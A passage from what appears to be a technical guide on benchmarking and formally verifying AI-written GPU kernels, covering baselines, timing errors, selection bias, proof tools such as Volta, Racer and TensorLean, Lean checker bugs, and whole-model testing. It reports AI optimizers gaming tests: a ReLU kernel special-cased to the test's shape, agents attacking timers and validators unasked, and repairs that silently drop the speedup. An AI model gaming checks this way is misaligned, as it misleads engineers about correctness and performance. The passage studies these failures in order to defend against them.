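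Extra repetitions cannot fix an unfair comparison. In Korolev's project, one version briefly looked twice as fast as another because the two did different amounts of work. A comparison of two GPUs showed no difference because the program had run everything on the first one. Another measurement was 0.047 milliseconds in one session and 0.060 in each of three later ones, and the usual statistics from the first session did not reveal the discrepancy. The procedure therefore requires separate sessions.

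### What the new kernel has to beat

A speedup also depends on the baseline, the version the new kernel is compared with. *KernelBench-Verified*, a July 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Stanford, shows how much the baseline matters. KernelBench normally compares candidates with PyTorch in full fp32. The researchers used one line of code to turn on TF32, a faster but less precise mode for matrix multiplication. They also added hidden tests with larger, smaller or negated inputs.

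The test covered seven language models and kept the fastest correct kernel from five attempts per task. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, as were those of the other six models.

| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Single operations | Chains of operations |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 baseline, standard tests | 1.37 | 1.67 |
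| Hidden tests added | 1.17 | – |
| TF32 baseline instead | – | 0.88 |
| Both changes | 0.90 | 0.85 |

For chains of operations, nearly all of the drop came from the baseline, because these chains spend most of their running time on matrix multiplications and convolutions. Hidden tests mattered more for single operations. One GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU returned its input unchanged whenever the shape matched the test's. It passed the standard test, with a reported speedup of 374 times, because that test lacked negative inputs, as described earlier.

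TF32 is a fair baseline only if the contract allows its lower precision. In that case, the team can get much of the gain by changing one setting and has no new kernel to verify. The study also made its baseline easier to beat by not using PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. A team should compare a candidate with both what it runs today and the best version it could get by changing settings.

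Language models can still beat PyTorch. In bf16, where PyTorch uses the fast matrix units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels ran chains of operations 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. But in the main test, 28% of its correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. On a model server, this can reduce the number of requests that fit on the GPU at once and cancel the speed gain.

The researchers then had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the source code of the 453 kernels that had passed all tests and still beat the TF32 baseline.

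| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | 6 |
| Flagged only by GPT-5.5 | 34 |
| Flagged only by Claude | 8 |
| Flagged by neither | 405 |

The first row contains the six exploits mentioned earlier, but a manual review found that two of them were ordinary specialization for one shape. One of the other four had a reported speedup of 8.3 times but multiplied each prediction by the wrong label. It passed because the task's only output is an average over about a billion random values, and the error hardly changed that average.

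The count of four wrong kernels is probably too low. The eight that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra, but their errors happened to stay within the tolerance. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged differed in how they handled NaNs or other special cases, so whether they are wrong depends on the contract.

### The hardware's minimum time

A kernel cannot finish before the GPU has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data. Since the GPU can do both at once, the minimum time is the larger of two numbers:

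- operations / peak operations per second
- bytes moved / peak bytes per second

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on an H100 GPU. Each of the 16.8 million outputs needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion operations per second, these take 0.14 milliseconds. The GPU must also read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number, which moves about 101 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes 0.03 milliseconds. The minimum is the longer of the two times, 0.14 milliseconds.

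If the old kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, the largest possible speedup is about 1.4 times. A reported speedup of 3 times would require more than twice the GPU's peak arithmetic speed, so either the new kernel must have skipped some of the work or the timer must have missed some of it, as with the altered timers and hidden queues described earlier.

The other possibility is that the calculated minimum is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat any result below it as a reason to check both the kernel and the calculation. Their formula uses only the input shapes, so it can overstate the work required if the input values allow a shortcut. In one KernelBench task, for example, only the upper triangle of the output matters, so a kernel can legitimately skip the other half.

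The calculation must also use peak hardware speeds, because typical speeds give an estimate, not a minimum. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, used a typical bandwidth to estimate that updating a language model's parameters at the end of a training step would take 59 milliseconds. The measured time was 56 milliseconds, and nothing was wrong with the measurement.

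The same researchers caught a faulty softmax kernel by this kind of reasoning. Its reported speedup was 283x, which is impossible for an operation that spends most of its time moving data. The kernel had written only 0.3% of its output.

The minimum also shows how much of a speedup comes from a slow baseline. Chun compared the three competition kernels with the time needed just to move their weights:

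| Kernel | Baseline, relative to minimum | Final version, relative to minimum | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projection | 4.6 | 1.22 | 3.75 |
| Attention output projection | 14.0 | 1.25 | 11.17 |
| Feed-forward block | 21.3 | 1.11 | 19.16 |

All three final kernels are close to the minimum, so their speedups differ mainly because some baselines were more wasteful than others. Chun measured these minimums with small test programs and does not consider them proven limits. But Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum.

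### The fastest of many candidates

Choosing the candidate with the fastest timing overstates its speed. Suppose 100 candidates are all exactly as fast as the old kernel, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The most favorable of the 100 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, so the winner looks about 5% faster than the old kernel.

| Equally fast candidates | Average apparent gain of the winner |
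|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |

The fix is to time the winner again on fresh runs and report only the new result. Averaging it with the old result would keep part of the error. If a team re-times ten finalists and picks the fastest, it has selected again and needs to time that winner once more.

Running each candidate more times also helps. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces the error from 2% to 0.4% and the winner's false gain to about 1%. Averaging does not reduce errors that affect a whole session, such as those Korolev found.

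*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports how much selection inflated scores in a search for better AI agent software, rather than kernels. Three winning versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the system selected them, but only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. Inflated scores can also block progress. In another run, one lucky score became the standard for later candidates, and the system rejected the next eight. An optimizer should therefore re-measure each winner before comparing new candidates with it.

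Agarwal and colleagues report that three claimed kernel speedups disappeared when they timed the kernels again. Re-timing also once led them to retract a real speedup, because their timing loop paused between runs, which let the GPU's clock speed drop.

### From one kernel to the whole program

Even a real speedup may barely affect the whole program. The fraction of total time saved is

share of total time × (1 − 1/speedup)

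If a kernel takes 8% of a program's running time, making it twice as fast reduces the total running time by 8% × 0.5 = 4%. Even reducing the kernel's time to zero would save only 8%.

In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published measurements of this share for seven workloads on A100 GPUs. They sorted the running time by kernel. Matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention from established libraries counted as already well optimized. Operations such as normalization, softmax and table lookups counted as within reach of AI-generated kernels. (The remaining time is mostly overhead such as copying.)

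| Workload | Already well optimized | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
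| Recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% |

On 12 recommender tasks, GPT-5.6 beat the best baseline in five (41.7%), with a median speedup of 1.552 times, which saves 35.6% of a kernel's time. The estimated time saved in practice for recommender inference is therefore 58.2% × 41.7% × 35.6% = 8.6%.

For language models, the paper's table lists savings of 1.3% to 2.5%, but these are based on the success rate and speedup from the recommender tasks. Using the 37% success rate and 1.235x speedup from ordinary KernelBench tasks gives savings of 0.6% to 1.2%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary.

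These estimates hold only if generated kernels cannot improve the library code. That is plausible for NVIDIA's heavily tuned matrix routines, but not everywhere. In *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels for Arm CPUs. In two language models, these kernels processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as the fast path of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program. Baseten and Together AI also report gains far above 1% for their own services (42.3% and 28%). A team should therefore profile its own workload before generating kernels.

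A profile gives only an estimate of the gain, because a new kernel may need extra work outside the timed part, such as copying data or resetting counters. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) includes a check for this work in a checklist for kernel agents. If a kernel saves 20 microseconds but its input needs 15 microseconds of reformatting, the real gain is five microseconds. The final measurement should cover complete requests in the serving software, with the usual mix of input lengths and batch sizes. A comparison on live traffic comes later, during release.

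### Other shapes and other hardware

A new kernel can be faster on average but slower on some input shapes. Suppose the current kernel spends 30 of every 100 milliseconds on short inputs and 70 on long ones. The new version is 1.5 times as fast on short inputs but only 0.9 times as fast on long ones. Using it everywhere cuts the total to 20 + 77.8 = 97.8 milliseconds, while using it only for short inputs cuts the total to 20 + 70 = 90. The team should therefore time each common shape separately and weight each result by the share of production time spent on that shape.

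Changing the number format can also reverse a result. In one *KernelBench-Verified* task, GPT-5.5 fused the four operations after a matrix multiplication into one kernel. The resulting program ran 1.70 times as fast as the baseline in bf16, but only 0.21 times as fast in fp32 with the TF32 baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* explains that matrix multiplication takes longer in TF32, so the fused steps matter less. That would explain a smaller speedup but not a nearly fivefold slowdown, so the fp32 version must have lost time elsewhere too.

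Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compared several ways of producing kernels on four GPUs from two vendors. On matrix multiplication, kernels from two AI tools were generally 20–50% slower than those from compilers that automatically try many settings. But on one data-center GPU, one of the AI tools produced a normalization kernel 2.6 times as fast as the alternatives. A result on one operation or GPU is therefore weak evidence of how a tool's kernels will perform on another.

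Huang and colleagues found that AI agents adapt unevenly to new hardware. On an established set of Arm vector instructions, the best agents' kernels ran at 2.74 times the speed of a general-purpose vision library but only 0.70 times the speed of Arm's hand-tuned kernels. On a newer set of matrix instructions, the agents' kernels were much slower than the experts'. A team that buys new hardware should therefore time the old and new kernels again on that hardware, and should not assume that an agent can quickly retune them.

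The measured speedup also depends on the test machine. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), 235 AI-written kernels averaged 5.30 times the speed of the official baseline on the researchers' own machines, where the clocks were unlocked, but 4.47 times in the benchmark's official timings. The difference varied by kernel, so no single correction factor was accurate for all of them.

### Repairs that remove the speedup

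When a fast kernel fails a test, the optimizer usually tries to repair it. The easiest repair is often to remove the optimization, for example by having one thread do work that many threads had shared. The repaired kernel is correct but may be slower than the kernel it was meant to replace.

Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026) call this "repair by degeneration" in *CUDA Beaver*. In May 2026, they gave seven language models 213 broken CUDA programs with their error messages and allowed up to five attempts at each. GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the programs when there was no speed requirement, but only 15.5% counted as repaired when they also had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as a reference version.

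Part of this drop reflects how hard it is to reach a 1.5 times speedup, but about a third of the programs that failed the first attempt and passed a later one were also slower than the reference. The share ranged from 9.1% to 56.2% depending on the model. Some of these programs may already have been slow before the repair, but nobody can check this because timing a program that does not work is not meaningful.

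A timing taken before a kernel is repaired no longer counts. The optimizer should time the repaired kernel again and compare it with the version in production, because comparing it with the broken kernel or the previous attempt can hide a loss of speed.

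## Proving a kernel correct

A softmax kernel for rows of four fp32 numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and tests can try only a tiny share of them. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification on every allowed input. Most verification tools calculate with letters instead of numbers, just as one line of algebra proves that (x + y)² equals x² + 2xy + y² for all x and y.

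When someone calls a kernel "verified", they may mean any of these properties:

- **Memory safety:** the kernel never reads or writes outside its arrays.
- **Freedom from races:** the result does not depend on which thread is quicker.
- **Equality over the real numbers:** the kernel would compute the right formula if computers never rounded.
- **A rounding limit:** the kernel's actual output stays within a stated distance of the formula.

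The difference matters, because a kernel that fills its output with zeros is memory-safe and free of races.

### Two versions of softmax

Softmax is simple enough to illustrate several kinds of proof. A plain version for a row of four numbers uses four threads, one for each number. Each thread raises e to the power of its number and writes the result to shared memory. After a barrier, each thread adds up all four results and divides its own by the total.

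FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, uses a streaming version that needs no shared memory. It goes through the row once and keeps the largest number so far, m, and a running total, d. For each new number v, it sets m′ to the larger of m and v and updates the total:

d′ = d · e^(m − m′) + e^(v − m′)

At the end, it divides e^(x − m) by d for each number x in the row. The two versions have different code and round differently.

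### Comparing two kernels by algebra

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, prove that these two versions compute the same formula. Their tool, Volta, works on PTX, the lowest-level instruction language that NVIDIA documents publicly. CUDA and Triton kernels both compile to PTX, so the tool does not need to know who or what wrote the kernel. It runs each kernel as follows:

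1. It gives every input number a letter, here x₀ to x₃.
2. It runs thread 0 until the thread finishes or reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on, and records which threads use each memory cell.
3. If two threads use the same cell without a barrier between them, and at least one of them writes, it reports a race. If every thread is waiting and none can continue, it reports a deadlock.
4. At the end, each output cell holds a formula. The tool subtracts the reference's formula from the new kernel's and checks whether the difference is always zero.

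In the streaming version, every term contains the factor e^(−m), which cancels:

e^(x₀ − m) / (e^(x₀ − m) + … + e^(x₃ − m)) = e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + … + e^x₃)

The right-hand side is the plain version's formula. If someone removes the barrier from the plain version, thread 0 reads thread 1's cell before thread 1 has written it, and Volta reports a race.

Volta tries only one execution order. Driscoll and colleagues proved that this is enough, because if one order finishes without a race or deadlock, all orders produce the same formulas. A test result, by contrast, applies only to the order that happened to occur during the test.

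Volta took less than three minutes to check each kernel in the study. It took 46 seconds to check an AI-written convolution that had gone through 13 rounds of optimization and ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It took 42 to 53 seconds to check each of three matrix multiplication kernels from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Volta also checked the seven versions of a summing kernel in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial and found races in the last three. Those versions rely on groups of 32 threads running in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

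The method works only if the tool can determine every branch and memory address in advance. This excludes sorting and top-k selection, where the next step depends on the data. Volta also does not support square roots of unknown values, which rules out RMSNorm. It compares only the first block of each kernel. The textbook matrix kernel from the beginning, which left 576 cells unwritten, would pass because its first block works correctly.

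Racer uses the same approach but runs all blocks, and also runs programs that launch several kernels in a row. It also treats the contents of uninitialized memory as unknown. In one library, a kernel added its partial sums to an output cell that nobody had set to zero. Racer's formula for that cell was the sum plus c, where c is whatever the cell held before. A test would miss this bug if the cell happened to contain zero.

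Exact formulas also expose mistakes that are smaller than any sensible tolerance. A normalization kernel in the FlagGems library recovers a variance by squaring and inverting a stored value, which gives the variance plus a small constant ε. The kernel should then subtract ε but adds it instead. If the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the result is off by 0.002%.

*Racer* reports these results for its 2,408 library kernels:

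| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equal to the reference for at least one launch setup, no problem found | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 14 | 0.6% |
| Refused because of an unsupported feature or execution limit | 499 | 20.7% |

Of the 82 bugs in the study, 76 were new, and 41 of those have been confirmed. The researchers estimate that a tester who tried every possible input but compared only the outputs could have found 47 of the 82. Volta found nine. These comparisons favor Racer because the list contains only bugs found with its help.

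### Annotating generated code

A verification tool can also check a kernel without comparing it to a second one, if someone adds notes about what each thread may do. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write these notes for AI-generated CUDA code. An existing verifier, VerCors, then checks the notes against the code.

For the plain softmax, the notes could use permissions that add up to 1 for each memory cell. A thread can write to a cell only if it holds the whole permission, but it can read the cell with any fraction.

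| Stage | What thread 0 holds |
|---|---|
| Before the barrier | 1 for its own cell, nothing for the other three |
| After the barrier | ¼ for each of the four cells |

Before the barrier, each thread can write only to its own cell. Afterwards, all four threads can read every cell, but none can write. The verifier checks that every access has the permission it needs, so a race is impossible. If the language model writes a wrong note, the proof fails, and the team loses time but does not accept an unsafe kernel.

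*ProofWright* reports proofs of memory and thread safety for 74% of the generated kernels on KernelBench's Level 1, which consists of single operations. Verification added about three minutes per kernel. The other 26% may still be safe, because a verifier can fail to find a proof for safe code.

Proofs that the kernel computes the right function cover a much smaller class: element-wise operations such as ReLU, where each output depends only on the input at the same position. Softmax is outside this class because each output depends on the whole row. So a team could prove that a softmax kernel is safe without knowing whether it divides by the right total.

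Some tools are designed to prove that a kernel is safe without checking that it computes the right result. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) presents an early version of a system that proves kernels access memory safely and use barriers correctly. It would accept a kernel that subtracts two arrays when it should add them. With such a proof, the compiler can leave out bounds checks that would slow the kernel down.

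### Writing the code and the proof together

Kuiper is a programming framework in which the author of a kernel also writes its specification and proof. For softmax, the author would specify that the input is a row of N numbers in GPU memory and that each output equals e^xᵢ divided by the sum of the exponentials over the row. The framework rejects the program if the proof does not show that the code meets this specification.

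The programmer has to write down conditions that ordinary CUDA code leaves unstated. In Kuiper, the textbook matrix kernel's specification would include its multiple-of-1,024 requirement, and any program that launches the kernel would need a proof that it meets that requirement. The launch with 576 missing cells would then fail before it reached a GPU.

Writing such proofs used to take experts a long time. Martínez and Sorensen report verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks, with language-model agents writing almost all of the code. This is strong evidence that writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle for simple operations. It is weaker evidence about production kernels, which are often fused and heavily tuned. A verified kernel can also still be slow.

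A kernel that has been proved correct can still fail a test. Some of the verified matrix multiplications failed KernelBench's check because of tolerance and precision, although their algorithm was correct.

### Proving compiled code against a formula

Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK released TensorLean in November 2026. It combines a mathematical specification with a check of the compiled code. According to *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026), it proves that a kernel has no races, finishes, returns the correct output within a tolerance, and leaves all other memory unchanged. Its specifications resemble the contracts described earlier, with separate parts for the formula, the memory that may change, the layout, the tolerance and the conditions on the inputs.

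For the streaming softmax, the proof would go roughly like this:

1. A person or a language model writes the softmax formula in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.
2. The compiler turns the unmodified kernel into PTX.
3. The tool works out which memory accesses must happen before which others, and uses this to rule out races.
4. It runs the PTX with letters instead of numbers and derives the final contents of memory.
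5. It proves that these contents match the formula, and calculates separately how much rounding can add.

Loops are the hard part of the proof. Volta runs through every iteration for one fixed row length, while TensorLean looks for a statement that stays true from one iteration to the next. In the streaming softmax, the statement is that d equals the sum of e^(x − m) over the numbers processed so far. When a new number arrives, multiplying d by e^(m − m′) replaces m with m′ in every term, and the kernel then adds the term for the new number. The statement is still true, so this argument covers any number of iterations.

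The team checked 149 kernel instances, including every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4. It proved 83 correct and found 38 bugs through the other 66. One was a race in FlashAttention-4 that had not shown up in 17,760 test runs. By the formula for clean tests, that many runs only put an upper limit of about 0.017% on the failure rate.

The specifications total 10,278 lines, about 69 per instance. That is far fewer than the 151,285 lines of kernel source, but somebody has to read the specifications carefully.

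| Tool | Memory safety | No races | Correct over real numbers | Rounding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | First block | First block | First block, fixed sizes | No |
| Racer | Yes | Yes | Fixed sizes | No |
| ProofWright | Yes | Yes | Element-wise operations | Not reported |
| Pasham's Rust system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kuiper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| TensorLean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

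"Yes" means that the tool can establish the property for kernels it supports, not that it succeeds for every kernel.

### Bugs in established libraries

TensorLean's 38 bugs were all in well-known projects:

| Project | Bugs |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 23 |
| Liger-Kernel | 7 |
| TileOPs | 3 |
| TileLang | 2 |
| DeepGEMM | 2 |
| Triton | 1 |

Of the 102 FlashAttention instances, 46 (45%) failed a proof because of a bug in the source code. This does not mean that 45% of FlashAttention's results are wrong. The 46 failures come from at most 23 bugs, since several instances can share the same faulty code. Half of the 38 bugs involve memory access errors, and some of those may never change an output on current GPUs. In one harmless case that Driscoll and colleagues describe, 64 threads read a shared array of 48 numbers, and the extra threads got zeros on all three GPU generations tested.

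Still, experts have written and used these libraries for years, and Racer flagged 8.2% of their kernels as possibly buggy, so it would be unfair to compare AI-written kernels with flawless human code. Biberstein and colleagues found bugs in 8.6% of the AI-written kernels in Sakana AI's archive that had passed the usual test. The two studies used different tools and tasks, and some of the libraries may contain AI-written code, so the similar rates prove little. But they don't support verifying AI-written kernels while exempting the library kernels they replace.

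The reference kernel can be wrong. If it has a bug, proving a new kernel equivalent to it proves that the new one has the same bug. When a comparison fails, an engineer should therefore check both kernels against the formula.

### What exact arithmetic leaves out

A proof over the real numbers can show that two kernels are equal even if one of them fails in practice. For example, Volta correctly proves that the two softmax versions compute the same formula. But for the row (100, 100, 100, 100), the streaming version returns 0.25 four times, while the plain version overflows because it does not subtract the largest number first. A team that replaced the streaming version with the plain one would get NaNs for this row.

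Volta also ignores precision, treating a conversion from fp32 to fp16 as if it changed nothing. It therefore gives the same formula for a sum of 4,096 ones in fp16, which stops at 2,048, as for the same sum in fp32, which reaches 4,096. These proofs also do not cover how a kernel handles NaNs and infinities in its input. Mishandling them was the most common violation in Shah and Shrestha's audit.

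Driscoll and colleagues chose exact arithmetic because fast kernels reorder sums, which changes the rounding, so requiring bit-for-bit equality would rule out most of them. Proofs of a maximum rounding error exist, but Driscoll and colleagues consider them uninformative because contrived inputs make the worst case huge.

The matrix-vector multiplication from earlier shows how large this gap can be. It adds 1,048,576 products in fp32, and each addition can be off by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the running total. If all these errors had the same sign, the result could be off by about 6%. The textbook kernel's result differed from PyTorch's by only 0.02%. A test with a 6% tolerance would be useless, because a kernel could skip one product in twenty and still pass.

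TensorLean avoids this problem by requiring the algebraic error to be exactly zero and applying the limit only to rounding error. A kernel that skips products fails however loose that limit is. A worst-case limit is therefore more useful with an algebraic proof than without one, although it may still be too loose to show that a model's answers stay the same.

### What a proof leaves to trust

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) explains that language models can write proofs without having to be trusted, because Lean checks each step. People still have to trust the specification, the conditions on the inputs, the mathematical description of PTX, the program that reads the PTX, and Lean's own proof checker.

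The specification is probably the weakest of these. For the KernelBench task whose answer is always zero, a kernel that only writes zeros is provably correct. Conditions on the inputs can be too narrow. If they allow only rows whose length is a multiple of 128, the proof does not apply to a row of length 129. If they contradict each other, no input satisfies them, and every kernel passes. As with a validator, a team should test the specification with a few deliberately broken kernels, trying to prove each one correct and checking that the proof fails.

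*LARK* (2026), a system for proving AI-written kernels in Lean, lists eight premises that all its proofs share. One, which directly concerns softmax, treats the kernel's rounded value of log₂ e as exact. LARK needs this premise because GPUs usually calculate e^x as 2^(x · log₂ e), which would not exactly equal e^x with the rounded value. Another premise is that the Lean version of the PyTorch module is accurate. LARK tests this by running both on random inputs and describes the result as evidence, not proof.

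A proof about PTX also assumes that NVIDIA's software translates the PTX into machine code correctly and that the chip is correct. Tools that check CUDA source code rely on one more compiler stage. This is a real risk, since two of TensorLean's 38 bugs involved compilers that had produced wrong code.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Lean accepts a theorem only after a small program has checked its proof. (Lean's developers call this program the kernel, but it is unrelated to GPU kernels.) In July 2026, the developers fixed two bugs that allowed the checker to accept false theorems. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running alongside the checker.

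The other bug attracted more attention. The Collatz conjecture predicts that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean had dropped part of a type definition before checking it, so an invalid expression in that part went unnoticed. The developers had a fix an hour after they received a short version of the false proof.

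The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because the copy used was a week old and had a different bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues from this that independent checkers are of little use, and reports no known case in which one caught an error that the main checker had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. His argument is stronger here, since the bug was already fixed in the newest nanoda. But two checkers protect less well against an optimizer that searches for a weakness in both than against an accidental error.

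Lean's developers have since made such checks easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and rechecks it in an isolated environment. A stricter mode adds four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. To guard against compiler bugs, the developers also translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method.

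*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche, one of these checkers, to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. But kernel-writing agents have attacked timers and validators unasked, so a team should not rely on agents leaving Lean bugs alone.

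A check mark in the editor is not enough to trust a proof. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up text. The proof checker's logic was not at fault. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. For a GPU kernel, this means reading the final theorem, looking for skipped steps and added assumptions, and running the exported proof through several current checkers.

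These remedies do not help with tools that work outside Lean. Racer relies on SymPy, a general algebra library, to simplify its formulas. Volta's central theorem has a machine-checked proof, but the proof covers a simplified language, not Volta's own code.

### Are tests enough?

Martínez and Sorensen argue that tests can never be sufficient for AI-written kernels. A kernel has too many parameters, connected by complicated conditions, and an optimizer can exploit any difference between what the test checks and what people want. Better tests close individual gaps, but others remain. The race that went undetected in 17,760 runs supports their argument, as do the bugs whose errors stayed below the tolerance.

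The main objection to proofs is that they cover too few kernels. Racer did not accept about a fifth of the library kernels. Volta does not support the asynchronous operations that many of the newest kernels use to copy data while they calculate. Koska and colleagues have a mathematical model that includes these operations and branches that depend on data, but a kernel that the model can describe still has to be proved correct.

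Most proofs also apply only to fixed sizes. In one comparison, Racer took an average of 5.5 seconds per kernel at the original size. Checking an RMSNorm kernel at that speed for every row count from 1 to 65,536 would take about 100 hours. A team would have to choose which sizes to check, much as it does for tests, including awkward ones such as 129, or use a method that covers all sizes at once.

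The time a proof takes is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Volta took about two minutes to verify a large matrix multiplication, roughly 50 times the 2.6 seconds that the agent workload described earlier needed to test a candidate. That is too slow for every candidate in a search but fast enough for the few that might go into production.

The objection that a specification may be wrong is harder to answer, because an optimizer can exploit a gap in a specification just as it can in a test. But a specification is usually much shorter than the kernel, and a person can read it, while nobody can read through all the inputs that a test suite leaves out.

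Martínez and Sorensen are right that passing tests does not establish correctness, but current proofs do not replace tests. Thousands of tests missed the race in FlashAttention-4, which was caught when a proof failed. Volta, however, accepts the plain softmax, which fails a single test with the number 100. For an important kernel, a team should use tests to discard bad candidates, try to prove the finalists correct at the sizes used in production, and test separately for overflow, NaNs and precision.

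If the tool cannot process a kernel or cannot determine whether it is correct, the team still does not know whether the kernel is correct. An optimizer that treats either outcome as a pass may increasingly produce code that the tool cannot analyze. An engineer should review these kernels, because researchers in the Racer study found six of the 82 bugs only by reading kernels that the tool had left undecided.

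## Testing the whole model with the new kernel in place

A language model runs hundreds of kernels to produce a single token, and the output of each becomes the input of the next. An error that passes a kernel test may shrink as later kernels run, or it may change the model's answer. To find out which, a team has to run the model with the candidate kernel and compare its answers with those of the unmodified model.

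### 1,160 accepted kernels in 13 models

In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 1,160 published kernels in 13 models that answer questions, solve math problems, classify images or transcribe speech. Some kernels came from CUDA-L1, an AI system that optimizes CUDA code, and the rest from KernelBench's public leaderboard. All had passed the standard test with KernelBench's tolerances. In each of 2,739 trials, the researchers replaced one operation wherever it occurs in a model and compared the model's final outputs with and without the replacement on the same inputs.

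| Effect of the replacement | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Changed at least one output | 55.28% |
| Made at least one right answer wrong | 41.66% |
| Moved accuracy by at most half a point | 94.7% |
| Lowered accuracy by more than half a point | 4.4% (121 trials) |
| Lowered accuracy by more than 1 point | 2.3% (64 trials) |
| Lowered accuracy by more than 50 points | 0.4% (11 trials) |

Most replacements affected very few inputs. In half of the trials, at most 0.07% of the outputs changed.

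The worst result came from Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model from Google. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test with four options per question, fell from 67.0% to 5.5%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. The same thing happened in a similar fp16 case, where two kernels for the model's final layer each lowered accuracy by 59.5 points. For 840 of the 1,000 questions, at least one option's score was NaN or infinity. A third kernel for the same layer changed no answers. Checking the model's scores for NaNs and infinities would have exposed the two bad kernels almost immediately.

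In ConvNeXT, an image classifier, two of three kernels for one operation lowered accuracy on one set of images by about 52 points in all three number formats, while the third did not lower it. All three kernels calculate the same sums of products, and the main visible difference is which threads fill which cells. Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause, so reading the source code would probably not have revealed the problem.

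### Rounding or a bug?

A correct kernel can still change a model's answer. A model usually picks the token with the highest score, and if the top two scores are 12.31 and 12.30, a rounding difference of 0.02 can swap them. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding in language models, describes this effect. In a long answer, one different token can change everything after it.

This explains why the results depend strongly on the number format and the task. The table shows the share of outputs that changed in the median trial.

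| Model and task | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, image classification | 0% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, math problems | 0% | 2.4% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, multiple choice | 0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, math problems | 0% | 5.9% | 33% |

For Qwen3-8B in bf16, 18% of the math answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. About 3% of the answers went from right to wrong, and nearly as many went from wrong to right. The other changed answers were apparently wrong both times.

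The model's confidence helps distinguish rounding from bugs. For tasks with a fixed set of options, Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. In trials where up to 1% of the outputs changed, 95.5% of the changes were on inputs with a gap below five percentage points, although these made up only 11.3% of the inputs. In the 35 trials where more than 10% changed, the model changed its answer on 62.4% of the inputs with a gap of at least 50 points. If a new kernel changes many confident answers, an engineer should look for a bug even if accuracy has barely changed.

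### Which operations are sensitive

Wang and colleagues also ran 6,928 trials in which they kept the original kernels and added random errors to the outputs of one operation. The next table shows results for Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in fp16 with errors of up to 0.01, which KernelBench's fp16 test accepts.

| Operation with added errors | Questions that went from right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
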